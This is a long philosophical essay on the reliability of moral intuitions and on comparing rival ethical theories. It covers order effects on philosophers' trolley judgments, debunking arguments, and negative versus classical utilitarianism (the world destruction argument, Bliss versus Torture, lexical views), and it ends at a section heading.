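Philosophers sometimes reply to such experiments that their own intuitions are better than those of untrained people, just as a radiologist sees more in an X-ray than a patient does. According to Tobia et al., this defence works only if philosophers' moral intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority think moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) points out that the defence is relatively easy to test by giving philosophers the same experiments.

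*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Among the philosophers, 54 percent rated the switch and the push the same when the switch came first, and 73 percent did when the push came first. The figures for people outside universities were 53 and 68 percent. The 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a competence or specialization in ethics were no less affected by the order, at 50 and 75 percent.

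The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. This would explain why one may turn the trolley but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine at the end of the questionnaire if they had seen the switch case first, and 46 percent if they had seen the push case first. The order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, also varied. Seventy percent endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged them to judge the cases within a pair differently, and 28 percent did when the order of both pairs encouraged them to judge the cases alike.

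If philosophers choose principles to fit the judgments they have just made about the cases, agreement between the two is weak evidence for either. This would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, but the result is not robust. In the 2015 study, philosophers were about equally likely to endorse the doctrine whichever order they saw the cases in (59 and 62 percent), although the order still affected their judgments about the cases.

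In the 2015 study, half of the respondents were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected their answers no less. On their first disaster question, 32 percent of philosophers preferred the gamble when the outcomes were described in terms of people being saved, and 79 percent when they were described in terms of people dying. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Ethics specialists gave the two trolley cases the same rating 26 percent of the time in one order and 56 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 52 percent for the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

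Horvath and Wiegmann later got results slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five well-known biases on ethicists and laypeople. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases slightly less than they affected the laypeople.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results, and still doubt that someone like Thomson would rate the push and the switch alike in one order and differently in another. A questionnaire also leaves out much of what philosophers do. Thomson took more than twenty years to change her mind about the switch, and did so by comparing it with many other cases. Such work may correct errors that a minute's reflection does not. But nobody has shown that it does, so a philosopher cannot answer the experiments merely by pointing to their training.

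### Greene's brain scans and Singer's argument

A stable, widely shared intuition may still have an explanation that gives us no reason to think it true. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) looked for such an explanation of the trolley verdicts. In each of two experiments, they scanned the brains of nine people who were responding to 60 dilemmas. They classified a moral dilemma as personal if the agent would seriously injure a particular person other than by redirecting an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal and the switch case is not.

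During the personal dilemmas, brain areas previously linked with emotion were more active, and areas linked with working memory were less active. People who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. McGuire and colleagues later showed that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the proposed act. The brain activity findings do not depend on the response times, but they come from a small sample of eighteen people.

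In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Natural selection therefore gave us a strong emotional aversion to violence of that kind. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch until recently, so we have no comparable aversion to it. Singer concluded that the difference between our reactions has no moral significance and is no reason to give up utilitarianism.

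Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, asked which premises such an argument needs. He thought the best version ran roughly as follows:

1. The intuition that pushing the man is wrong is a response to the close and personal way in which the push causes harm.
2. Whether someone causes harm in a close and personal way makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition is a response to something that makes no moral difference, and we should give it no weight.

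Brain scans and evolutionary history can support only premise 1. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which Singer defends on the ground that it seems true on reflection. Huemer (2008) makes the same point in *Revisionary Intuitionism* about Singer's view that we have no less reason to help people who are far away. Singer relies on the intuition that distance is irrelevant, so he is preferring one intuition to another rather than doing without intuition.

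Psychology is still useful despite Berker's reply. Most critics of utilitarianism would also say that touching the victim is morally irrelevant in itself, so if premise 1 were true, they would have to discount the intuition by their own standards. They could not have discovered premise 1 by reflection alone. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that people are responding to closeness and not to something morally relevant.

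That evidence is mixed. In the 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the average rating was 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for the switch. Replacing the shove with a lever and a trapdoor removed about half of the difference between pushing and switching. The other half may arise because the agent in Drop still uses the victim's body to stop the boxcar, which critics of utilitarianism think does matter morally. Berker also cites a case of Kamm's in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. This is a close and personal way to kill someone, yet it seems permissible to many people.

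Knobe's review includes correlations that either utilitarians or their opponents could use in a debunking argument. People who do better on a test of reflective thinking give more utilitarian answers to trolley cases, which may suggest that non-utilitarian answers come from haste. But people with more psychopathic traits also give more utilitarian answers, and people with more concern for others are more drawn to prohibitions on harm. To use any of these correlations, a philosopher has to say whether reflection or concern for others is the better guide to moral truth in these cases.

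### Whether the argument threatens utilitarianism too

Singer also needs to explain why evolution should make us doubt moral intuitions when it doesn't make us doubt our eyes. Huemer gives the usual answer, which is that natural selection favours accurate perception because an animal that wants to avoid predators does better if it has true beliefs about where they are. Values set an animal's goals, and selection favours whichever goals lead to more offspring, whether or not they are good. If objective moral truths exist, selection would have led us to them only by coincidence.

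Stated this generally, the argument also applies to utilitarian intuitions. Utilitarians believe that suffering is bad and happiness is good, and these beliefs have an obvious evolutionary explanation, since pain helps us avoid injury and pleasure leads us to eat and have sex. Concern for others' well-being probably also began with care for offspring and allies. If an evolutionary origin discredits the footbridge intuition, it seems to discredit these convictions too.

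Singer answers that utilitarianism rests on the judgment that everyone's well-being matters equally. Evolution would not have produced this judgment, he argues, because selection favours people who care more about their own children than about strangers. This defends impartiality, but an impartial theory still needs an account of what is good for people. A utilitarian might add that anyone in severe pain can tell directly that it is bad, without relying on an evolved intuition. A critic may then reply that they can tell just as directly that killing the man is wrong. The evolutionary argument cannot settle which of them is right, because it applies to both judgments.

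### Huemer's ranking of intuitions

Huemer accepts that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort many moral intuitions, but he would keep those that these forces are unlikely to have produced. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusting any that few people share or that praise one's own society, favour behaviour likely to spread one's genes, or favour oneself. He thinks most traditional prohibitions in sexual morality fail these tests.

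The footbridge intuition does rather well by comparison. Many people share it, and it doesn't make them or their society look better. Its main weakness is that it may come from emotion, which Huemer thinks is more likely to distort judgments about concrete cases than about abstract principles. Few people get upset about a principle for adding up the value of lives. Evolution and culture are also more likely to have shaped our attitudes to specific kinds of behaviour than to principles that hardly anyone considers.

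But intuitions about abstract principles have often been wrong too. Huemer concedes that people tend to judge a generalization by typical examples. For instance, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause may seem obvious, but it fails if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him, because the second would have killed him otherwise. Philosophers have given up many principles because of such counterexamples. Huemer thinks that moderately general principles, such as "adultery is wrong", are open to both kinds of error.

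He therefore gives most weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without calling anything good or bad. One is that if a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B given that one does A, then it is wrong to do both. He uses the second against a modest prohibition, on which certain ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring a slightly greater benefit to someone else. Suppose an agent can perform either or both of these actions:

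| Action | Effect on first person | Effect on second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If A and B each harm someone in the forbidden way, the prohibition implies that each is wrong. The formal principle then implies that doing both is wrong, even though doing both would leave both people better off. Someone who finds this unacceptable has to give up the formal principle or change the prohibition. The revised prohibition could say that B doesn't harm the second person in the forbidden way if A more than makes up for the loss. Huemer leaves open whether this works and presents the case only to show how formal intuitions could justify revising a strong conviction about harm.

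Formal intuitions may deserve extra weight, but they too can have counterexamples. Huemer also lists a simpler version of his principle, that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. But two drugs might each be lethal alone and cure the patient when a doctor gives them together. Giving either drug alone would then be wrong, but giving both would be right. The principle needs the phrase "given that one does A" to avoid this result, and people may not notice that the phrase is missing until they think of such a case.

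Huemer argues that formal intuitions come from insight into the nature of goodness or permissibility. His reason is that when someone offers a counterexample to a formal principle, we call it a paradox instead of simply dropping the principle. But philosophers also call Russell's contradiction a paradox, and the principle about collections that led to it is false. Our reluctance to give up a principle shows how firmly we hold it, but doesn't show that it is true.

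### What follows when an intuition fails a check

Huemer distinguishes two ways to lose a reason for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to distrust the belief's source. A successful explanation of the footbridge intuition would be an undercutting defeater. It would remove one of the critic's reasons to think the push is wrong without giving the utilitarian a new reason to think it is right.

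Sharon Street argues that if evolution has contaminated our moral judgments, reflection cannot correct them, because we would be testing contaminated judgments against other contaminated judgments. Huemer replies with the example of a detective who interviews six witnesses separately about the number plate of a getaway car. Two give the same number, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number that two of them agree on is almost certainly right, because they are extremely unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. Similarly, a coherent group of moral intuitions might be accurate even if most of our intuitions are not.

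The analogy requires mistakes to be independent, and a shared evolutionary bias would skew many intuitions in the same direction. But a bias is easier to correct for when its direction is known. Weinberg argues that we need to know an instrument's error profile, meaning the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, as well as how often it is right. The experiments provide part of this profile for intuitions. They give reasons to be wary of judgments about the switch case made after considering the push case, and of preferences between risky programmes when the description mentions only deaths or only survivors.

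If a judgment changes with the order or wording of the questions, philosophers should give it less weight or ask for it again under better conditions, for example with both orders and both wordings in view. They should do the same when the judgment favours their own theory. But these effects are no reason to doubt that torturing someone for fun is wrong, because nobody has found that judgment to depend on the order of the questions.

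## Putting the same objection to the rival theories

Suppose the footbridge intuition passes every check and is good evidence against utilitarianism. That alone is no reason to adopt another theory, because the other theory may conflict with an equally trustworthy intuition. This supports a norm of comparison, on which an implication counts against a theory relative to a rival only if the rival avoids it without implying something as bad.

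The norm is about how two theories compare overall. In the calculation with invented numbers, the push still counted against utilitarianism, but the objection to the rival theory outweighed it.

### Why a critic owes a comparison

Chappell defends the norm by discussing puzzles often treated as problems for utilitarianism alone, such as how to value future generations and whether to gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He thinks these puzzles arise for everyone. A complete moral theory needs some account of beneficence (doing good for others) and of how to act under uncertainty. Rawls was not a utilitarian, but he thought that an ethical doctrine which ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy". W. D. Ross held that beneficence is one of several basic duties. When no other duty applies, we ought to do what beneficence requires, so a follower of Ross has to say what that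 is.

Chappell argues that if every possible answer to a puzzle has drawbacks, nobody can refute utilitarianism by pointing to the drawbacks of the utilitarian answer. The critic has to propose another answer and show that it is the least bad. Chappell suspects that people associate the puzzles with utilitarianism because it is clear enough to yield answers, while defenders of other theories often say nothing. He compares these defenders to skilled politicians who avoid committing to a position, and he denies that leaving a gap in a theory solves the puzzle.

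This charge needs some qualification, because a theory that covers less has fewer ways to be false. Someone who claims only that it is wrong to kill an innocent person for the benefit of others has taken no position on future generations, so no verdict on that subject can refute them. But if their claim is true, some answer to the question about future generations must be true as well. If every answer consistent with their claim is hard to believe, and some answer consistent with a rival is not, their silence has hidden a real objection to the claim. To compare the theories fairly, a critic can either leave out the questions that one of them doesn't address or first complete that theory in the most favourable way.

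### Refuting and replacing theories in science

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, claimed that scientists give up a paradigm, the framework that guides research in a field, only when they have another to replace it, and never merely because it conflicts with observations. They decide by comparing both paradigms with nature and with each other. For sixty years, physicists who applied Newton's theory to the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth, predicted only half of the observed motion. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. Newton's theory also gave the wrong motion for Mercury. This time the theory was wrong, but physicists kept it until Einstein offered a better one. Kuhn concluded that either no scientific theory ever faces counterinstances or all theories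 face them at all times.

Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but only Einstein's theory gave physicists a reason to reject it. His rule was "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". Lakatos also warned that an apparent refutation may rest on a false assumption. According to Prout's theory, all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole numbers. Chemists measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. But they had wrongly assumed that their purifying procedures left a single pure substance. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of heavier and lighter atoms.

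The parallel with ethics is imperfect. For Lakatos, a theory is better than its rival if it rules out more observable states of affairs and some of its new predictions come true. Moral theories make no such predictions, so philosophers have to compare them partly by relying on the intuitions in dispute. Physicists also needed some theory to calculate orbits, whereas people can refrain from pushing a man off a bridge without one. And critics of Kuhn's history argue that astronomers rejected Ptolemy's system before they had a successor to it.

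### Four steps for making the comparison

To apply the norm, a philosopher needs an analogue, a case built to put to a rival theory the same objection that was put to the first. The work has four steps:

1. Generalise the objection, by stating what is repugnant about the verdict without mentioning the theory that implies it.
2. Build the closest analogue for the rival, changing only what is necessary to make the rival imply a similar verdict.
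3. Compare the two cases on the same dimensions, such as how many people suffer, how badly, and what anyone gains from it.
4. Look for a relevant difference, one that makes one of the verdicts worse by standards that neither side has chosen to suit its own theory.

Robert Nozick's utility monster shows why we need to isolate an objection before putting it to rival theories. The monster gains far more well-being from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to it. Chappell points out in *Negative Utility Monsters* that readers may dislike this implication because it is so demanding or violates rights, but many other cases raise those objections too. The distinctive feature of the monster case is that one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

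To test whether that is objectionable, Chappell imagines a being who cannot die and is in constant agony, and a pile of unowned resources. A resource that would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give this being a year's relief from torture. He finds it very plausible that the being should get everything. If so, there is nothing wrong in principle with letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's, and readers must be objecting to something else in Nozick's case. They may be failing to imagine a creature happy enough to fit the description, or they may care more about relieving misery than about making a happy creature happier.

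That last thought favours prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But a critic who becomes a prioritarian because of Nozick's monster must then consider a similar monster, which Theron Pummer calls the Priority Monster. It is so much worse off than everyone else that giving it the slightest relief could justify imposing great harms on the rest of us.

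### Negative utilitarianism and its versions

Philosophers have made this kind of comparison in most detail for negative and classical utilitarianism. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no alternative yields less total suffering. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who suggested replacing "maximise happiness" with "minimise suffering" (Fricke 2002, *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*). Fricke found no version based on pleasure and pain satisfactory as a theory of benevolence, but thought that two versions based on preferences deserved further study.

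The name covers several theories:

- The strong version, defined above, gives happiness no weight. Knutsson and Vinding describe it as an impartial view concerned only with minimising suffering.
- A slightly amended version uses happiness to break ties between outcomes that contain equal amounts of suffering.
- Weak versions give happiness some weight, but less than suffering. Toby Ord's description, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point by point critique of why I’m not a negative utilitarian* quotes, includes theories that give it "a lot less weight".
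- Lexical threshold versions imply that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.
- Joseph Mendola's principle, which Knutsson lists as a relative of these theories, would have us improve the worst moment of experience anywhere in the world.

A critic who refutes the strong version may leave the others untouched, so it matters which one an argument is about.

### The world destruction argument

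The best-known argument against the strong version is that it would require killing everyone. Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in Swedish in 1955, against a form of consequentialism that he himself held, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. An act is right if and only if no alternative yields a smaller sum of suffering.
2. Someone can painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth. If they do, there will be no more suffering, and if they do anything else, there will be some.
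3. So it is right to kill everyone (from 1 and 2).
4. It is not right to kill everyone.
5. So premise 1 is false.

In his 2019 paper on this argument against negative utilitarianism, Knutsson observes that many philosophers who use it favour another form of consequentialism, usually classical utilitarianism. He argues that it gives them no reason to prefer their own theory, because similar arguments apply to both. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that a utilitarian apparently cannot object to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people. According to Knutsson, hardly anyone in the academic literature has mentioned this since, while philosophers still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

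He describes five cases, which he calls elimination arguments:

| Case | What someone can do | Theory that Knutsson presents it against |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when future suffering would otherwise outweigh future happiness | Classical |
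| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with other beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater, perhaps only slightly | Classical |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who would have slightly more well-being in total | Classical |

Some invented numbers show how the theories come apart:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
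|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 150 | 60 | 90 |

Negative utilitarianism implies that the agent should kill everyone and replace nobody, while classical utilitarianism implies that the agent should kill and replace everyone. If the killing would inevitably lead to replacement, negative utilitarianism forbids it, but classical utilitarianism still requires it. So each theory endorses killing everyone in some cases where the other doesn't.

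### Whether classical utilitarianism does better

A classical utilitarian might say that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. He also thinks the two theories are about equally likely to ever require such a killing in real life. Suffering animals could evolve again on an empty Earth, and surviving humans might prevent suffering elsewhere, so a negative utilitarian has reasons to keep humanity alive. Both kinds of utilitarian have reasons to cooperate with people who disagree with them. But advanced artificial intelligence may be the invention most likely to cause human extinction, and it could also create vast numbers of new sentient beings. Classical utilitarianism is more likely than negative utilitarianism to favour this kind of killing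 with replacement. These considerations are so speculative that they hardly support either side.

Knutsson then argues that killing everyone would be less of a loss than critics assume, because most sentient beings fare badly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Many wild animals die soon after birth. If most sentient beings do fare badly, future suffering might outweigh future happiness. Classical utilitarians would then have to approve of the same killing in the actual world too, unless they expect the distant future to be much better.

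He thinks his strongest argument is that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public. Killing people to make room for happier beings seems to lack any such excuse, which does make Suboptimal Earth look bad. But the comparison doesn't help negative utilitarians with Paradise with Suffering. The vet's patient is itself in pain and the officer shoots the person who poses the threat, whereas the victims in Paradise with Suffering are happy and threaten nobody, and killing them might spare someone only a moment's discomfort.

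Knutsson denies that there is any positive well-being to lose. Looking back on the high points of his life, he finds mainly relief, sometimes mixed with excitement, and nothing he would place above neutral. When other people say their experiences are positive, he suspects they disagree with him about how to classify experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone could say. A reader who agrees with him will find Elimination much less objectionable. But most people think they have had good experiences, and they will find this defence as hard to accept as the verdict it is meant to support.

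Classical utilitarians can also defend replacement directly. One answer in an online discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?*, asks why it would be bad if something vaporised you in your sleep and a perfect copy of you appeared a millisecond later. If personal identity does not matter, replacement may not be such a loss. Negative utilitarians cannot use this reply for Elimination, where nobody appears afterwards. The reply is only partial, because the new beings in Suboptimal Earth are not copies of anyone. They would have none of our memories or attachments and would finish none of our projects.

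If the objection is simply that it is wrong to kill everyone, Knutsson makes a good case that the two theories are about equally vulnerable to it. In Suboptimal Paradise, negative utilitarianism even permits killing everyone without replacing them, since no option would contain any suffering. But someone who finds Paradise with Suffering repugnant may instead be objecting to the claim that an empty world is *better* than a paradise with a little pain in it. Classical utilitarianism does not imply this. Knutsson deliberately sets this complaint aside because he thinks the traditional argument gets much of its influence from portraying the negative utilitarian as a violent fanatic. Testing the complaint about value separately requires a case in which nobody kills anyone.

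### Bliss versus Torture

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many familiar counterexamples have little force in a comparison of the two theories, since classical utilitarianism faces analogous ones. He looked for a new case without an analogue. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against negative utilitarianism”*, which he wrote for the Center for Reducing Suffering, quotes the case and responds to it. Gustafsson calls it Bliss versus Torture. The same people live equally long whichever option the agent chooses:

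- Bliss: everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick.
- Torture: one person gets a century of torture, and everyone else gets a century with no pleasure and no pain.

Let *n* be the number of people, *p* the suffering in a pinprick, *t* the suffering in a century of torture and *b* the happiness in a century of bliss. Total suffering is *np* in the bliss option and *t* in the torture option, so negative utilitarianism requires choosing torture whenever *n* is greater than *t*/*p*. If a century of torture is a billion times as bad as a pinprick, a population of just over a billion is enough. Classical utilitarianism requires choosing bliss, because total happiness minus suffering is *n*(*b* − *p*) in the bliss option, which is positive, and −*t* in the torture option, which is negative.

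Letting happiness break ties would not help the negative utilitarian, because the two options contain different total amounts of suffering. Weak versions of negative utilitarianism do better. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the bliss option has a value of *n*(*b* − *wp*) and the torture option a value of −*wt*. The bliss option then has the higher value unless *w* is so large that a pinprick outweighs a century of bliss.

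Gustafsson argues that the bliss option is better on almost any plausible measure. Everyone would strongly prefer it, it is more equal, the worst off are better off in it, and it contains less torture. It also involves no killing and no change in who exists, so a defender cannot reply with the cases Knutsson used.

Vinding replies that the case is repugnant mainly because one person suffers torture so that others can avoid pinpricks. If we remove the bliss and give everyone a neutral century followed by a minor pain, classical utilitarianism also requires the torture when the population is large enough. This control case is useful because it shows that the two theories share part of the problem. But the original case still seems worse, because the people who avoid a pinprick in it also lose a century of happiness.

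### Torture for tiny pleasures

Vinding then offers two analogues of his own. A micro pleasure is a tiny pleasure that exactly offsets an equally intense micro pain, according to classical utilitarianism. The options in Torture for Micro Pleasures are:

- Neutral: everyone gets a century with no pleasure and no pain, followed by a micro pain.
- Torture: one person gets a century of torture. Everyone else gets fifty years of micro pains and fifty years of micro pleasures, followed by two more micro pleasures.

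If *u* is the size of a micro pleasure, the sum of well-being is −*nu* in the neutral option and 2(*n* − 1)*u* − *t* in the torture option. If *t* is a billion *u*, classical utilitarianism requires the torture for any population above about 333 million. As in Gustafsson's case, the neutral option is more equal, contains less torture and is better for the worst off.

Gustafsson had considered a case like this in a footnote. He answered that if the micro pleasures match the pains in intensity, two extra pleasures should be enough to outweigh the pains, and that a reader who doubts this is probably imagining pleasures that are too weak. If the intensities do match, he argued, most people would be better off in the torture option, or at least not overwhelmingly worse off. Vinding objects that this assumes what a negative utilitarian denies, that pleasure can outweigh pain at all. He also complains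 that it ignores the worst feature of the case, that someone is tortured for a century to give other people micro pleasures.

The objection about begging the question is fair, but it applies to both sides. On both theories, tiny gains add up until they outweigh the torture. The negative utilitarian counts everyone except the victim in Bliss versus Torture as one pinprick better off if the agent chooses torture, and the classical utilitarian counts everyone except the victim in Vinding's case as three micro pleasures better off. Kuhn thought that scientists comparing successive theories also lack a neutral language, although *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* quotes him as insisting that they can compare them anyway.

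One way to compare the two objections is to ask which life people would choose for themselves. Nearly everyone would presumably choose a century of bliss with a pinprick over a century of nothing, and would care a great deal about the choice. Few would care much whether they got a neutral century or a century of barely noticeable pains and pleasures. By this test, Gustafsson's case is worse for negative utilitarianism than Vinding's is for classical utilitarianism. But some people find it worse to torture someone for pleasures that nobody would miss than to torture someone to prevent pain.

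Vinding's second analogue, Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures, gives people more to care about:

- Neutral: everyone gets a century with no pleasure and no pain.
- Torture: one person gets a century of torture. Everyone else gets fifty years of torture and fifty years of correspondingly intense pleasure, followed by one micro pleasure.

The sum is zero in the neutral option and (*n* − 1)*u* − *t* in the torture option, so classical utilitarianism requires the torture if there are more than about a billion people. Vinding expects most people to prefer the neutral life. He cites an informal survey of 99 people in which roughly 45 percent said they would refuse to endure even a minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

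A classical utilitarian can answer that nobody has experienced pleasure as intense as torture is painful, so readers imagine less pleasure than the case specifies. A forum post also called *Against Negative Utilitarianism* similarly suggests that nothing in the world today can make people as happy as torture makes them miserable, although future technology might. If that is right, the intuition about Vinding's second case is weak evidence, for the same reason as other intuitions about cases that readers cannot picture. Gustafsson's case is less open to this doubt, because a reader who replaces the pure bliss with an ordinary happy life will still think it worth a pinprick. Classical utilitarians still cannot dismiss the idea of a pleasure that exactly offsets torture, because their theory assumes that pleasures and pains can offset each other.

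Vinding also denies that everyone would prefer the bliss in Gustafsson's case. Epicureans and many Buddhists think a life without pain is the best possible life, and would choose the neutral century. He allows that a larger majority might favour the bliss in Gustafsson's case than would favour the neutral lives in his own. But he calls the size of the majority an ad hoc criterion, and points out that most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The criterion is not ad hoc, because philosophers generally give an intuition less weight when many people do not share it. Vinding's better point is that the amount of torture matters as well as wide agreement, and his second case involves far more torture.

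Gustafsson's footnote also discusses a weaker analogue that Vinding suggested to him. There, classical utilitarianism requires torturing one person to give others a few micro pleasures, even though the alternative is a neutral century full of goods other than pleasure, such as knowledge and friendship. Gustafsson replied that if such things are good for people, we should add them to the classical utilitarian's account of well-being, and we would have no reason to become negative utilitarians. Vinding answers that one could also amend negative utilitarianism by counting the *absence* of knowledge or friendship as bad. The case may well refute a theory that values only pleasure, but it does little to show which of the two theories is better, because supporters of both could make the same kind of repair.

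### The escape through lexical views

A negative utilitarian can avoid Bliss versus Torture by holding that a century of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. The agent should then choose the bliss. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a lexical threshold view follows from principles that many people find plausible. There are two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
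2. However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the result worse than adding nobody.

The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that adding the same people to both populations never changes their ranking.

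If a single tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives, then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* barely bad lives, three as good as 3*k*, and so on. This contradicts premise 1, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. According to premise 2, for any number of good lives, there is some number of barely bad lives that would make the whole addition bad. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so adding it alongside the good lives must be bad too. Therefore, no number of good lives can make up for one tortured life.

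Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion and explores ways to reject the premises. Classical utilitarians would reject premise 1 because they think that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed number of tortured ones. The same kind of trade-off makes them prefer one person's torture to a vast number of pinpricks, so they cannot treat that implication as a minor problem and also keep premise 1.

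Some philosophers support lexical views with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen suspects they object to how the city uses the child. He imagines a case in which the child lives in a distant country and Omelas's happiness does not depend on her suffering, but the effort to save her would destroy the city. In this case, the reaction disappears.

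The extinction objection is also weaker against a lexical threshold view. The threshold may be so extreme that we cannot be sure any life will ever cross it. As Mogensen defines it, the view ranks only populations, so someone who accepts it may still have other reasons to preserve humanity, or may hold that killing people is wrong even if it leads to a better outcome.

Gustafsson has a separate counterexample to lexical thresholds. In one option, everyone gets a century of bliss, and one person then feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain that is only slightly too mild to count as severe. The lexical view requires choosing the century of pain, however many people there are.

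Vinding gives two replies. The first is that someone who believes in a sharp threshold could place it between discomfort and genuine pain, and accept that no amount of discomfort is as bad as one genuine pain. He adds that every standard theory has sharp thresholds somewhere, since classical utilitarianism implies that a barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no value, so it is unsurprising that they never add up to anything. It is much stranger that a century of almost severe pain for everyone should matter less than one brief pain that is hardly any worse. Vinding's second reply is that extreme suffering can outweigh any number of mild pains without a sharp line between them.

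The forum post mentioned above, *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, also argues against this. Suppose that a horrific headache contains 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units would presumably be worse than that one, and 25 headaches of 99,998 units would be worse still. After 99,900 such steps, the headaches contain only 100 units each, and there are 5 to the power of 99,900 of them. If "worse than" is transitive, these mild headaches are together worse than the horrific one. Anyone who denies this must reject one of the steps or transitivity. They might instead say that at some point the two sides cannot be ranked, which Mogensen finds more plausible than giving up transitivity. Classical utilitarians accept all the steps, so they must accept that enough mild headaches are worse than a lifetime of torture.

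For a large enough population, the theories require the following choices:

| Case | Classical | Negative, strong version | Negative, with a sharp threshold between mild and severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss versus Torture | Bliss and pinpricks | Torture for one | Bliss and pinpricks |
| The same case without bliss | Torture for one | Torture for one | Minor pains |
| Torture for Micro Pleasures | Torture for one | Micro pains | Micro pains |
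| Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures | Torture for everyone | Neutral lives | Neutral lives |
| Severe pain for one versus almost severe pain for all | Bliss and one severe pain | Bliss and one severe pain | A century of pain for everyone |

Counting rows would be a poor way to choose a theory, because Vinding's two analogues raise much the same objection and either side could write more cases that favour it. The result depends on how bad each verdict is, and people disagree about that. One respondent to the forum post shares the intuition that enormous bliss is worth a pinprick, but is more certain that it is wrong to torture someone for the sake of bliss, and would give up the first intuition if the two conflicted. The respondent also suggests a compromise, a weak version of negative utilitarianism on which an astronomical amount of bliss could outweigh torture. This gives the right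 answer in Bliss versus Torture, but it would still require torture if the amount of bliss were large enough.

Gustafsson's case is a stronger objection to the strong version of negative utilitarianism than the world destruction argument is, because its closest analogues do not match it in every respect. It gives people drawn to the strong version a good reason to consider a weak or lexical one. It does not show that classical utilitarianism is better than the weak or lexical versions, and Vinding's cases are a reason to doubt that it is.

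### Where a comparison is not enough

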